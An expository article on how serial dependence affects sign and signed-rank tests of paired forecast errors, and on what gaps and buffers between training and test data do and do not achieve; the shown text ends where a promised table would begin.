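# Independence in paired tests of forecast errors, and what a gap between training and test data provides

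## How two forecasts of one series are compared, and where dependence enters

A time series is a record of one quantity at successive times, such as a country's daily electricity demand. To compare two forecasting methods, forecasters usually have both predict the same stretch of a series, score each prediction against the outcome, and test whether the difference in scores is larger than chance would produce. Many use the sign test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, two simple procedures derived for independent observations. Observations in a time series are rarely independent. Today's demand resembles yesterday's, and a method that predicted too low yesterday often does so again today. Many researchers also keep the data used to fit a method separate from the data used to test it, sometimes with a gap of unused observations in between. Whether this separation provides the independence the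 tests need depends on which observations must be independent of each other.

### Ten days and two forecasts

A forecast's origin is the last time point whose data it may use, and its horizon, h, is the number of steps from the origin to the target value. A forecast of Thursday's demand from data up to Monday has h = 3. Many methods take only the p most recent observations as inputs, where p is a fixed number called the lag order. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, describe how forecasters train such a method. They cut the series into rows of p + 1 consecutive values, each starting one step after the row before, and use the first p values as inputs and the last as the target. Neighbouring rows therefore share p values.

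The invented figures below show demand in megawatts on ten days, with two forecasts for each day, both made the day before (h = 1). Forecast A is the "no-change" forecast, which repeats the previous day's demand. Demand on the day before the table begins was 500. Forecast B comes from a fitted model.

| Day | Demand | Forecast A | Forecast B | Loss of A | Loss of B | d_t | Rank of d_t by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
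| 1 | 503 | 500 | 510 | 3 | 7 | −4 | 3 |
| 2 | 498 | 503 | 504 | 5 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 522 | 498 | 500 | 24 | 22 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 532 | 522 | 535 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 545 | 532 | 541 | 13 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| 6 | 559 | 545 | 557 | 14 | 2 | 12 | 9 |
| 7 | 578 | 559 | 573 | 19 | 5 | 14 | 10 |
| 8 | 590 | 578 | 591 | 12 | 1 | 11 | 8 |
| 9 | 604 | 590 | 610 | 14 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 612 | 604 | 615 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

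A loss function assigns each error a number that measures how bad it is. The table uses the absolute error. Squared error is just as common, and Diebold and Lopez (1995) argue in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination* that the right choice depends on the decision the forecast is used for. The loss differential, d_t, is the loss of forecast A minus the loss of forecast B at the same time point, so a positive d_t means that B was closer. Over the ten days, A's average loss is 12.2 and B's is 5.9. This difference alone does little to establish that B is the better forecast. As Diebold (2012) points out in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, one of two equally good forecasts has to come out ahead in any particular sample.

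### The sign test and the signed-rank test

The sign test uses only the signs of the d_t, and eight of the ten are positive. Its null hypothesis is that the d_t are independent with a median of zero. Each has an even chance of being positive, so the number of positives follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of tosses, 56 have eight or more heads and 56 have two or fewer, so the two-sided p-value is 112/1024, about 0.11. *Forecast Comparison Based on Random Walks* (DelSole and Tippett, 2016) tabulates the critical counts. With ten comparisons, rejecting the null hypothesis at the 5% level requires one forecast to win fewer than two times or more than eight, so eight wins are not enough. DelSole and Tippett drop any event on which the two forecasts tie.

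The signed-rank test also uses the sizes of the d_t. The forecaster ranks the absolute values |d_t| from the smallest (rank 1) to the largest (rank T, where T is the number of scored time points) and adds up the ranks of the positive d_t. In the table the two negative values have ranks 3 and 1, which leaves 51 of the total of 55 for the positive ones. The null hypothesis is that the d_t are independent and that each has a distribution symmetric about zero. Each rank is then equally likely to belong to a positive or a negative d_t, and the sum has mean T(T+1)/4 and variance T(T+1)(2T+1)/24. For T = 10 these are 27.5 and 96.25, so the observed sum lies 2.4 standard deviations above its mean. Counting the possible sign patterns exactly gives a two-sided p-value of 14/1024, about 0.014. The signed-rank test rejects at the 5% level on these ten days and the sign test does not, because only the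 signed-rank test takes into account that B did worse by small margins on its two losing days.

Differences of equal size share the average of their ranks. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (Urbano, 2026) gives an example: the differences −0.4, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 have ranks 2.5, 1, 2.5 and 4, and the ranks of the positive ones sum to 6.5. Most software drops differences of zero. The choice of loss matters more for the Wilcoxon test than for a test that uses only the signs. Under squared error, the signs in the table stay the same because the closer forecast still has the smaller loss, but the order of the sizes changes and the rank sum moves from 51 to 52.

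A zero median of d_t means that each forecast wins equally often. Diebold and Lopez stress that this is not the same as equal median losses. Nor does it imply equal average losses, since A could win half the days narrowly and lose the other half badly. Symmetry about zero is a stronger condition, under which the median and the mean of d_t are both zero, but it can fail even when the two forecasts have equal average losses. Urbano simulated skewed differences with a mean of exactly zero. At the 5% level, the signed-rank test rejected in 11.7% of samples of 50, 62.9% of samples of 500 and every sample of 5,000, while the ordinary t-test rejected in 5.0% to 5.6%. The draws were independent, so serial dependence did not cause these rejections. The signed-rank test correctly rejected symmetry, but a researcher would be mistaken to read its rejections as evidence of unequal average accuracy. Urbano's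 subject is search engines, and the skewness of forecast loss differentials needs to be checked case by case.

A test's size is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the null is true, and it should equal the stated level, such as 5%. Its power is the probability that it rejects the null when the null is false. For the sign test with T = 10, the size is 22/1024, about 2%, because the number of wins is a whole number and the next cut-off would push the size above 5%. If B had an 80% chance of winning each day, independently of the other days, the power would be about 38% with 10 days and about 98% with 40. These figures come from multiplying probabilities across days, which is valid only if the days are independent. Under positive serial dependence, the true size can be far above the stated level.

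### What pairing removes

On day 3 of the table, demand jumped by 24 and both forecasts missed by more than 20, yet d_t is only 2. Some days are hard to forecast by any method, and pairing removes this shared difficulty by subtracting one loss from the other on the same day. DelSole and Tippett note that forecasts tend to fail on the same events, so tests that treat the two sets of losses as independent samples are seriously biased.

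Diebold supposes that the loss of A is x_t + a_t and the loss of B is x_t + b_t, where x_t is the common part. Then d_t = a_t − b_t, so x_t cancels even if it drifts without limit. Some serial dependence (dependence between values of one series at different times) may cancel too. Diebold and Lopez raise this possibility for horizons longer than one step, where the errors of neighbouring forecasts overlap, because the overlap may cancel if it is the same for both forecasts.

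Dependence between days need not cancel, though, because subtracting within day 6 and within day 7 does not make the two results independent of each other. In the table, d_t rises from −4 to 14 and then falls to 5, and its autocorrelation at a lag of one day (the linear form of serial dependence) is about 0.68. That figure is rough, with only ten points, but the cause is clear. From day 3 demand rises every day, so the no-change forecast lags every day, while B keeps up. Diebold names this kind of forecast, one that falls short of the best possible, as the most obvious source of serial correlation in loss differentials.

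Neither test statistic reflects the pattern, because shuffling the ten rows would leave the count at 8 and the rank sum at 51. A check for zero autocorrelation is also not enough to establish independence. Diebold and Lopez point out that forecast errors can be uncorrelated and still dependent, for instance when large errors of either sign cluster together.

### Splits, leakage, gaps and buffers

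Before scoring any forecasts, the forecaster chooses which part of the series to fit on. A chronological split uses the earlier part for training and the later part for testing. It is meant to prevent leakage, which is the use in training of information that a forecaster would not have at the forecast origin, or that makes the test score too favourable.

A random split, which is standard in much of machine learning, can cause leakage here. If days 5 and 7 are in the training set and day 6 is in the test set, the method only has to fill in a value between two known neighbours, one of which lies in the future. Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, measured the effect on about 3.88 million records, taken once a second, from a Canadian icebreaker. They scored predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and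 0 for predictions no better than the average. Two methods built on decision trees, random forest and XGBoost, reached 0.99 and 0.98 under a random split and −0.36 and −0.10 under a chronological one. Changed conditions in the later months may explain some of that fall, since tree-based methods do badly when fuel use leaves the range they were trained on. However, the penalised linear models in the same comparison scored better under the chronological split than under the random one, so the later period was not harder for every method.

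Hewamalage and colleagues make an exception for purely autoregressive models, whose only inputs are past values of the series. They accept random splits for estimating the average accuracy of these models, provided the series is stationary (its distribution does not change over time) and the model leaves no autocorrelation in its errors. A chronological split does not prevent all leakage. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes a software package for detecting leakage, warns that information from the future can also enter through preprocessing, if a researcher computes features from later observations.

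Even in a chronological split, the last training rows are right next to the first test rows. A gap is a set of observations between the two that are neither training targets nor scored. *Time Series Cross-Validation*, the documentation for tscv, a Python package for making gaps, has a toy example in which the true rule is that y equals the previous value of x. The wrong rule, y = 1 − x, happens to fit the first four points perfectly and also passes a test on the fifth. If the researcher leaves the fifth point out as a gap and tests on the sixth, the wrong rule fails. A wider gap reduces the dependence between training and test data as long as dependence in the series fades with distance. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026), a study of alerts from a network intrusion detector, trains on the first 70% of the record, tests on the rest, and removes everything within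 30 minutes of the split on both sides.

A buffer is a gap whose observations serve only as lagged inputs to the first test forecasts. With p = 3, h = 1 and training targets ending at time 80, the forecaster sets aside times 81 to 83 and scores from time 84, whose three inputs are the values set aside. Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, get the same arrangement by splitting the series first and then cutting the input windows within each part, so that the opening values of the test part can only be inputs. They warn against cutting the windows before the split, because those windows can straddle the boundary. A careful design can also do without a buffer. *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (2026) assigns each row by the time of its target and allows inputs up to h steps earlier, so the first test forecast uses values from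 the preceding block. This is not leakage, since a forecaster at that origin would already have those values.

### Which independence the tests need

Dependence between the training data and the test data can make a method's losses smaller than they would be in real use, and d_t is then a poor measure of the difference between the two forecasts. A gap between the training and test data helps with this problem. The d_t within the test period can also depend on one another. Each d_t may then still be a fair score, but ten of them carry less information than ten independent ones would.

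The sign test and the signed-rank test assume that the d_t within the test period are independent of one another. Diebold and Lopez state this assumption for the series under test, which here is d_1 to d_T. Neither statistic uses training data.

Loss differentials can be dependent even when the forecasts involve no training data. Diebold's treatment of loss differentials covers forecasts from surveys, market prices and expert judgement as well as from models. Two panels of experts have no training set to separate from the test data, but one panel can still beat the other for months. In the table, forecast A has no fitted parameters. If someone had fitted B's model on data ending ten years before day 1 and it had produced the same forecasts, the differentials would still be −4, −1, 2, 7 and so on.

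*TimeSeriesSplit*, a routine in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, has a setting for the gap between training and test data. Its documentation gives an example with twelve observations numbered 0 to 11, test sets of two and a gap of two. The first round trains on 0 to 3, skips 4 and 5, and tests on 6 and 7. The next trains on 0 to 5 and tests on 8 and 9. Observations 6 and 7 are neighbours whatever the gap, and so are 7 and 8. To move them apart, the researcher would have to change the distance between successive scored forecasts (the spacing), which the gap setting does not affect. Likewise, the chronological hold-out set from the icebreaker stops a model from interpolating between training records, but it does not make consecutive seconds within that set any less similar.

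The sign test drops the signed-rank test's assumption of symmetry but still requires the d_t to be independent, so switching to it does not correct for dependence. *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate* (2026) compares a repaired forecasting method with a failing baseline at 12, 24 or 10 successive origins, depending on the dataset, and the repaired method wins at every one. For 12 origins, the one-sided p-value is 2^−12, about 0.00024, under either test. The paper acknowledges that the origins overlap and the results are therefore not independent, and it falls back on the sign test. Its treatment of these p-values as "effect-size confirmations" rather than precise probabilities is easier to justify.

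## Why serial dependence invalidates the sign and signed-rank tests

In the demand table, forecast B won every day from day 3 onward. If wins come in runs like this, eight wins in ten days are weaker evidence than eight heads in ten coin tosses. How much weaker depends on how strongly the loss differentials are related to one another, and over how many days.

### Where the dependence comes from

One source of serial dependence is the forecast horizon, h. With h = 3, the error in Monday's forecast of Thursday's demand contains the surprises of Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. The error in Tuesday's forecast of Friday's demand contains those of Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, so the two errors share two of their three surprises. Diebold and Lopez give the general rule that the errors of an optimal h-step forecast are correlated up to lag h − 1 at most. In a random walk, where each value is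 the previous one plus an unpredictable shock, optimal three-step errors have an autocorrelation of 2/3 at one step, 1/3 at two steps and zero beyond that.

Diebold and Lopez think this shared part may cancel in d_t. Whether it does depends on the loss function and on how the forecasts differ. Suppose the shared surprises add 10 to both errors, while the forecasts' own mistakes add 2 to A's error and subtract 1 from B's. Under absolute error the losses are 12 and 9, so d_t = 3. With a shared surprise of 20, d_t is still 3. With a shared surprise of −10, the errors are −8 and −11, so d_t = −3. The size of the surprise cancels in these examples, but its direction determines which forecast wins. Under squared error d_t also depends on the size, since it is 63 for a surprise of 10 and 123 for a surprise of 20. Overlapping surprises therefore carry over into d_t when one forecast stays above the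 other for several days. If the forecasts swap places unpredictably from day to day, runs of wins need not occur. Diebold and Lopez recommend checking the data.

At h = 1 the forecast periods do not overlap, and the errors of an optimal forecast are uncorrelated, but those of a suboptimal forecast, such as the no-change benchmark in the demand table, may still be correlated. The benchmark's one-step error is the change in the series, so if successive changes have an autocorrelation of 0.5, its errors do too. The squared errors are more weakly correlated. If the errors are Gaussian with mean zero, the autocorrelation of their squares is 0.5 squared, or 0.25. Diebold and Lopez note that the no-change forecast is not necessarily naive for economic and financial variables. It is optimal for a true random walk, in which case its one-step errors are uncorrelated.

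Persistent regimes can produce dependence even when neither forecast has autocorrelated errors. In discussing how to combine forecasts, Diebold and Lopez give the example of an economic model that treats wages and prices in detail, which may do much better than a simpler model while inflation is high. They add that one method may learn faster than another, so its relative accuracy improves over time. In either case, d_t can be mostly positive for years, then mostly negative for years, and still average zero over a long enough record.

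### The variance of the sign count

Let I_t equal 1 if d_t is positive and 0 otherwise, so that the sign test counts S = I_1 + … + I_T. When each sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, each I_t has variance 1/4. Under independence the variances simply add up to T/4. Without independence, the covariance of every pair of days has to be added as well. There are T − k pairs of days that lie k days apart, and each pair enters the variance of the sum twice. Writing r(k) for the autocorrelation of the signs at lag k, the result is

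Var(S) = (T/4) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/T) r(k)],

with the sum running from k = 1 to T − 1. The mean of S stays at T/2. Dependence leaves the centre of the distribution where it was and changes its width, while the forecaster goes on using cut-offs from the binomial distribution.

The formula uses the autocorrelations of the signs, which are usually smaller than those of the d_t. For two Gaussian variables with mean zero and correlation ρ, the probability that both are positive is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). Subtracting 1/4 gives the covariance of the two indicators, and dividing by their variance of 1/4 gives a correlation of (2/π) arcsin ρ. A correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring differentials therefore becomes a correlation of 1/3 between their signs, which means that if B won yesterday, its chance of winning today is two in three.

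The signed-rank test's rank sum W is the number of pairs of days, counting each day paired with itself, whose two differentials add up to more than zero. For a day with differential d_t, the proportion of other days that give a positive sum is close to the probability that a differential exceeds −d_t. By symmetry this probability is F(d_t), where F is the cumulative distribution function of the differentials. In large samples, W minus its mean is therefore approximately T times the sum of F(d_t) − 1/2 over all days. The values F(d_t) are uniform between 0 and 1 and have variance 1/12, so under independence the variance of W is about T³/12, which agrees with the leading term of the exact formula T(T+1)(2T+1)/24.

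Dependence multiplies this variance by the same bracket as before, except that r(k) is now the correlation between F(d_t) and F(d_{t+k}). For Gaussian differentials that correlation is (6/π) arcsin(ρ(k)/2), where ρ(k) is the autocorrelation of d_t at lag k. The normal approximation still holds if the dependence fades quickly enough as the lag grows. Tran (1988) derived large-sample limits for rank statistics of this kind under such conditions in *Rank Order Statistics for Time Series Models*.

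### A worked example

Suppose each loss differential d_t is half the previous one plus an independent Gaussian shock with mean zero. This is a first-order autoregression, or AR(1), with coefficient 0.5. The two forecasts have equal average losses in the long run, and the distribution of d_t is symmetric about zero, so every part of the null hypothesis holds except independence. The autocorrelation of d_t is 0.5 at lag 1 and halves with each further lag.

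For the sign test, the first three autocorrelations of the signs are 0.333, 0.161 and 0.080, and the autocorrelations at all positive lags sum to 0.654. In a long test period, the variance of the count is therefore 1 + 2 × 0.654 = 2.31 times the binomial variance, and the standard deviation is 1.52 times as large. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects when the count is more than 1.96 binomial standard deviations from its mean, which is only 1.96/1.52 = 1.29 true standard deviations. A normal variable falls further out than that 20% of the time, so the test rejects a true null hypothesis about 20% of the time.

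The same steps give the other rows of the table. The ordinary t-test compares the mean of d_t with zero, so the relevant autocorrelations are those of d_t itself. They sum to exactly 1, which makes the variance of the mean three times what the test's formula assumes.

| Test | Autocorrelation at lags 1, 2, 3 | Variance multiplied by | True distance to the cut-off, in standard deviations | True size at the 5% level | True size with coefficient −0.5 |
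|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0.333, 0.161, 0.080 | 2.31 | 1.29 | 20% | 0.8% |
| Signed-rank | 0.483, 0.239, 0.119 | 2.92 | 1.15 | 25% | 0.1% |
| t-test | 0.500, 0.250, 0.125 | 3.00 | 1.13 | 26% | 0.07% |

The sign test does slightly better than the others because reducing each differential to its sign removes some of the dependence along with the magnitude. It still rejects a true null hypothesis four times as often as it should. A longer test period does not help, because the true variance and the assumed variance both grow in proportion to T. Their ratio settles at 2.31, and the test's size stays near 20% however many forecasts the researcher scores.

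Effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative, also measures the loss. For 100 of these differentials, it is about 43 for the sign count and about 33 for the mean. The effect is only a little smaller in a short test period. With T = 10, dependence raises the variance of the sign count from 2.5 to about 5.1, so eight wins are 1.3 standard deviations above the expected five instead of 1.9.

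The last column of the table gives results for a coefficient of −0.5, where a bad day for B tends to follow a good one. The signs alternate more than coin tosses would, so the count stays closer to T/2 and the tests hardly ever reject. Rejections under negative dependence can therefore be trusted, but the forecaster will often miss a real difference. This case seems less common for forecasts, since overlap, bias and regimes tend to raise the autocorrelation.

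Weak dependence can distort the tests as much as strong dependence, and it is harder to notice. Diebold and Lopez warn that the correction can be substantial even for a weakly correlated loss differential, because the autocovariances accumulate. If d_t had an autocorrelation of 0.1 at each of the first ten lags and none after that, the variance of its mean would also be triple its value under independence. In a sample of 100, an autocorrelation of 0.1 is about one standard error from zero, so a plot of the individual autocorrelations would probably show nothing unusual.

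### Dependence that does not fade

The AR(1) example has short runs, and a day's shock has almost vanished after about a week. Cai (2021), in *Some Finite Sample Properties of the Sign Test*, studied the opposite extreme, in which Gaussian observations all have the same positive correlation with one another, however far apart they are. Cai proved that the sign test then rejects a true null hypothesis more often than its stated level, for any sample of two or more and any level below 25%. The proof uses a version of the test that rejects at random in borderline cases, so that its size under independence is exactly the stated level. The excess rejections therefore come from the correlation, not from the coarse steps of the binomial distribution.

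When all observations are equally correlated, a larger sample makes the problem worse. With a common correlation of 0.1, the correlation between any two signs is 0.064, and the variance of the count is 1 + 0.064(T − 1) times its binomial value, or 1.6 times for ten observations and 7.3 times for a hundred. Cai's numerical results also show the size rising steadily with the number of observations. Equally correlated observations can be pictured as a shared shock plus independent noise. If the shock favours one forecast, more observations make its effect more visible. As the correlation approaches one, all the signs agree, and with six or more observations a unanimous result is significant at the 5% level.

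The nearest equivalent for forecasts is a regime that outlasts the test period. If a method happens to suit a two-year test period, every d_t shares that advantage, and scoring hourly forecasts instead of daily ones adds little evidence about other years.

Cai also showed that the sign test over-rejects when only two observations are correlated and the rest are independent. One pair adds only 2r/T to the bracket in the variance formula, where r is the correlation between the two signs, so the excess must be tiny when there are many observations. Still, the result shows that there is no threshold below which positive correlation between Gaussian observations leaves the test's size unchanged.

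### When dependent differentials still give a valid sign test

All these failures involve signs that help to predict other signs. The sign test remains valid under dependence that does not make the signs predictable. Suppose storms make demand erratic for a week at a time, so that large differentials follow large ones, but each day either forecast is equally likely to win, whatever has happened before. The d_t are then dependent, but the number of wins is still exactly binomial.

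The probability of any particular sequence of signs is the product of the probabilities of each sign given the signs before it. If each of these probabilities is 1/2, every sequence of T signs has probability (1/2)^T, as with tosses of a fair coin. The d_t meet this condition if they are independent with a median of zero, but they can also meet it without being independent.

Campbell and Dufour (1991), in *Over-rejections in rational expectations models*, proved a result of this kind for testing whether forecast errors are unrelated to information available when the forecasts were made. They multiplied each error by a quantity computed from earlier data and counted the positive products. The products depend on one another, because today's error can influence the multiplier of the next error. But given everything up to yesterday, today's multiplier is known and today's error is as likely to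 be positive as negative, so the count is exactly binomial. The multiplier must use only past data, so Campbell and Dufour centred it on a running mean or median instead of one computed from the full sample.

In their simulations with 100 observations, the t-test at a nominal 5% level rejected a true null hypothesis in 18.4% of samples when this feedback was strong. Two versions of the sign test, whose exact level was 3.5%, rejected it in 2.9% and 3.6% of samples.

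Coudin and Dufour (2009), in *Finite-sample distribution-free inference in linear median regressions*, named a series with fair signs a "mediangale". They adapted the name from the martingale difference, a series whose expected value is zero given its past. Their definition also conditions on the explanatory variables of a regression. It covers GARCH models, in which the variance depends on recent squared values, and stochastic volatility models, in which the variance follows a random process of its own. It does not cover autoregressive or moving-average errors, for which Coudin and Dufour had to give up exactness and rely on a large-sample correction for autocorrelation.

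The AR(1) example fails the condition for the same reason. When yesterday's differential was one standard deviation above zero, today's is positive with probability 0.72. The binomial argument requires the median to be zero given the past, but here it is zero only over the long run.

### The stronger condition for the signed-rank test

The signed-rank test can be invalid even when the signs are fair, because the ranks depend on the sizes of the differentials, and a sign may influence later sizes. For example, over two days, let d_1 be +1 or −1 with equal probability. After +1, let d_2 be +2 or −2 with equal probability, and after −1, let it be +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. Each sign is equally likely to be positive or negative given the past, so the number of wins is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, as the sign test assumes.

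After a win on day 1, the day 2 differential is larger in size, so the ranks of the positive differentials add up to 1 or 3. After a loss, the day 1 differential is larger in size, and the sum is 0 or 1. The standard tables give the sums 0, 1, 2 and 3 a probability of 1/4 each, but in this example 1 has probability 1/2 and 2 never occurs.

The signed-rank test requires that, *given all the magnitudes*, past and future, the signs are independent of each other and equally likely to be positive or negative. The ranks can then be treated as fixed numbers with random signs, which is how the tables are computed. The magnitudes may depend on one another in any way.

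Dufour (1981), in *Rank Tests for Serial Dependence*, gave an early example of a dependent series that meets this condition. He started from independent variables X_1, X_2, …, each symmetric about zero, and multiplied neighbours to get Z_t = X_t X_{t+1}. Z_1 and Z_2 share the factor X_2, so both tend to be large in magnitude when X_2 is. The signs of the X_t are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Each sequence of signs for the Z_t arises from exactly two sequences for the X_t, which differ by flipping every sign, so all sign sequences for the Z_t are equally likely. The magnitudes of the Z_t depend only on the magnitudes of the X_t, which are independent of the signs, so the usual tables for both tests remain exact.

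Dufour wanted to detect serial dependence, since positive dependence between neighbouring observations makes positive products more common. He applied the tests to the monthly errors of the forward mark-dollar exchange rate as a predictor of the later spot rate, during the German hyperinflation of 1921 to 1923. At a lag of one month, the sign test gave a two-sided p-value of 0.099 and the signed-rank test gave 0.047.

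A forecaster could try the same check on d_t, but the result is ambiguous when one forecast is better. In the demand table, eight of the nine products of neighbouring differentials are positive, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.039. Dependence would explain this, but B's superiority would also explain part of it. If B had an independent 80% chance of winning each day, 68% of the products would be positive on average.

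Luger (2001), in *Exact Non-Parametric Tests for a Random Walk with Unknown Drift*, stated the general condition that the joint density of the whole series must stay the same when any of its values change sign. A GARCH series with symmetric shocks satisfies this condition because its variance depends on the squares of past values. If the variance rises more after a negative value than after an equally large positive one, the condition fails and the signed-rank test is no longer exact. The sign test remains exact if each value is still equally likely to be positive or negative given the past.

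This failure may matter less in practice than the one in the AR(1) example. In 1991, Campbell and Dufour could not prove that their signed-rank tests were exact under feedback, but the tests rejected in 4.9% and 5.0% of samples in the simulation with strong feedback. They later proved in *Exact Nonparametric Orthogonality and Random Walk Tests* (1995) that both sign and signed-rank tests reject at their nominal levels in a wide class of models with feedback.

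### Which forecasts plausibly meet the conditions

The results of Dufour, Campbell and Luger concern forecast errors or changes in a series, not loss differentials. *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization* (Ehm and Krüger, 2017) deals with loss differentials directly. Its procedure multiplies each observed d_t by +1 or −1 at random and recomputes the test statistic, repeats this many times, and compares the original statistic with the results. The sign test applies the same idea to the number of positive d_t, and the signed-rank test applies it to the sum of their ranks.

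Ehm and Krüger note that the procedure implicitly assumes that flipping any subset of the signs would leave the joint distribution unchanged. This is stronger than requiring the expected d_t to be zero at each step given the past. They show that, under mild regularity conditions, the weaker requirement is enough in large samples for statistics built from sums of the d_t. A long-run average of zero is not enough, because the expected d_t can still depend on past values. In the AR(1) example, it is 0.5 after a value of 1.

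They also construct a strongly autocorrelated series with independent loss differentials, so autocorrelation in the data does not prove that the differentials are dependent. The series is the sum of two autoregressive components with the same coefficient. Each forecaster sees the current value of one component and only the previous value of the other, and forecasts optimally from these values. Both forecasts include everything predictable from the past, so A's error is the new shock to the component whose current value A cannot see, and likewise for B. Under squared error, d_t is the difference between the squares of these two shocks, so it is independent from one step to the next. If the shocks have equal variances, each forecaster is equally likely to win.

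Forecasts from models fitted to the same data are in a less favourable position. Suppose that at the origin A's forecast is 530 and B's is 540. B wins if the outcome is above the midpoint, 535. Given the past, B has a 50% chance of winning only if 535 is the median of the outcome. The two forecasts would have to miss that median by equal amounts in opposite directions at every step. If A's forecast were the median, A would win more than half the time and the null hypothesis would be false.

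The sign test needs a slightly weaker condition, because the signs have to be fair only given the earlier signs, not given all the data at the origin. The two models may be better on different days, provided that past wins do not help predict which model will win next. This is plausible for one-step forecasts that both use the recent past well and differ for reasons that change from step to step, such as two surveys whose respondents have different private information. It is implausible for a no-change benchmark on a trending series, or for a model whose bias drifts slowly.

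Ehm and Krüger apply their test to one-step forecasts that do not overlap. They compare a survey of professionals with a simple statistical model, using 186 quarterly forecasts of the probability of a US recession between 1968 and 2014. They reject the hypothesis that the model is at least as good as the survey, with p-values of 0.010 and 0.002 for two versions of the statistic. That hypothesis concerns average performance given what was known before each outcome, which is narrower than equal accuracy over the long run. Their one-sided test also relies on an inequality they conjecture but do not prove.

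For horizons beyond one step, even two excellent forecasts can fail the condition. With h = 3, the forecasters predict Thursday's value on Monday, and given the data up to then, Thursday's differential may be equally likely to be positive or negative. But Tuesday's and Wednesday's differentials contain surprises that are also part of Thursday's errors, so once those differentials are known, the two signs may no longer be equally likely. One remedy is to run the tests on subseries of every third differential, which avoids this overlap. Another is to estimate the long-run variance, which includes the autocovariances that the standard formulas leave out.

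## What a gap between training and test data achieves in theory

A gap separates the whole test period from the training data, but it doesn't space out the loss differentials within that period, as scoring every third forecast does. How long the gap should be depends on what the forecaster wants to keep out of the training rows.

### Counting the skipped origins

A row with origin t has the observations at times t − p + 1 to t as its p inputs and the observation at t + h as its target. If the last training row has origin a and the first test row has origin b, the last training target, at time a + h, must be known by time b. The forecaster therefore has to skip at least h − 1 origins between a and b, which is none when h = 1. With h = 3 and a first test origin of 800, the forecaster has to drop the training rows with origins 798 and 799, because their targets are at times 801 and 802. *The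 Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (Li, 2026) gives the same rule, that a row is usable for training at time t only if its target is known by then.

A stricter aim is for training and test rows to have no observations in common. The latest observation in the training rows is at a + h and the earliest in the test rows is at b − p + 1, so b must be at least a + h + p. The forecaster therefore skips at least h + p − 1 origins.

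Suppose a forecaster has 1,000 observations and trains on the first 800, with p = 12 and h = 1. The training targets run from time 13 to time 800, and the last training row has origin 799. Under the weaker rule, the first test origin is 800, so the forecaster can score all 200 remaining observations. Under the stricter rule, the forecaster skips origins 800 to 811. Observations 801 to 812 are the buffer, and the first scored target is at time 813, which leaves 188 targets. With h = 3, the buffer is the same, but the first scored target is at time 815, which leaves 186.

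Without the buffer, the inputs to the first test forecast are observations 789 to 800, which were also training targets. This overlap is not leakage, because the forecaster already has those values at time 800. Fitting the model on observation 801 and then "forecasting" it from origin 800 would be leakage, but the h − 1 rule already prevents this. Any benefit from the buffer, which removes 12 forecasts, must therefore be something other than preventing leakage.

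### Three meanings of independence

The tscv documentation requires a legitimate test set to be independent of the training set. With a gap between the two sets, independence could mean that they share no observations, that they are independent given the values in the gap, or that they are nearly independent because they are far apart.

Training and test sets that share no observations can still be statistically dependent. In the example, the last training observation is at time 800 and the first test input is at time 801. If the series is an AR(1) with coefficient 0.9, these two values have a correlation of 0.9. Even the first scored target, 13 steps after the end of training, has a correlation of 0.25 with observation 800.

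Independence given the buffer holds if the series is Markov of order p, meaning that once the last p values are known, earlier values give no further information about the future. An autoregression with p lags and independent shocks has this property. Given observations 801 to 812, everything from time 813 onward is then independent of observations 1 to 800, and so of any model fitted to them. The forecaster can treat the fitted models as fixed and the test period as a new run of the series that starts from those 12 values.

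This result is exact, but it holds only if p is at least as large as the true memory of the series. A forecaster may choose 12 lags because they forecast well, even though the series also has a yearly cycle or a moving-average component that 12 values do not capture. Any other model inputs, such as temperature, must also be part of the Markov property. The result does not rule out dependence within the test period, where observations 813 and 814 are still related given the buffer.

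Approximate independence requires only that dependence fades with distance. The usual measure is the β-mixing coefficient. Take everything that happens up to some time a, and everything from time a + g onward. Let P be their actual joint distribution, and let Q be the joint distribution they would have if the two parts were independent but each kept its own distribution. Then

β(g) = sup |P(E) − Q(E)|,

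where the supremum is over all events E and all times a. The coefficient is 0 if past and future are independent at that distance, and it never exceeds 1. A series is β-mixing if β(g) falls to zero as g grows.

Li uses the coefficient to bound the bias from dependence between training and test data. If losses lie between −M and M and all training data precede the test data, the expected loss on a test row differs by at most 2Mβ(g) from its value under independence between that row and the training data. If losses lie between 0 and M, subtracting M/2 from each halves their largest possible absolute value, so the bound becomes Mβ(g). The loss differential d_t can have either sign, so its bound remains 2Mβ(g).

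The distance g in this bound is the time from the last training observation to the earliest observation in the test row, including its inputs. With the 12-value buffer, these observations are at times 800 and 801, so the bound is only Mβ(1), which may be close to useless. To get β(50), the forecaster must also leave observations 801 to 849 out of the test inputs, which moves the first scored target to time 862. A buffer of length p therefore relies on the Markov property, and approximate independence requires a longer gap.

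The bound also assumes that losses have an upper limit. Squared and absolute errors have none in most statistical models, and a limit high enough to cover rare, extreme losses makes the bound very loose. If losses are usually around 10 but can reach 500, a coefficient of 0.02 still allows a bias of 10.

### The length of the gap and its cost

Li notes that the coefficient β(g) is at most √(I/2), where I is the mutual information between the past and the future at distance g, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For a Gaussian AR(1), I = −½ ln(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between two values g steps apart. When r is small, the limit on β(g) is about r/2, so at a correlation of 0.05 the bias is at most about 2.5% of M.

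With a coefficient of φ, the correlation at distance g is φ^g. The table shows the first distance at which the correlation drops below 0.05 and how many of the 200 observations after time 800 the forecaster can still score with p = 12 and h = 1.

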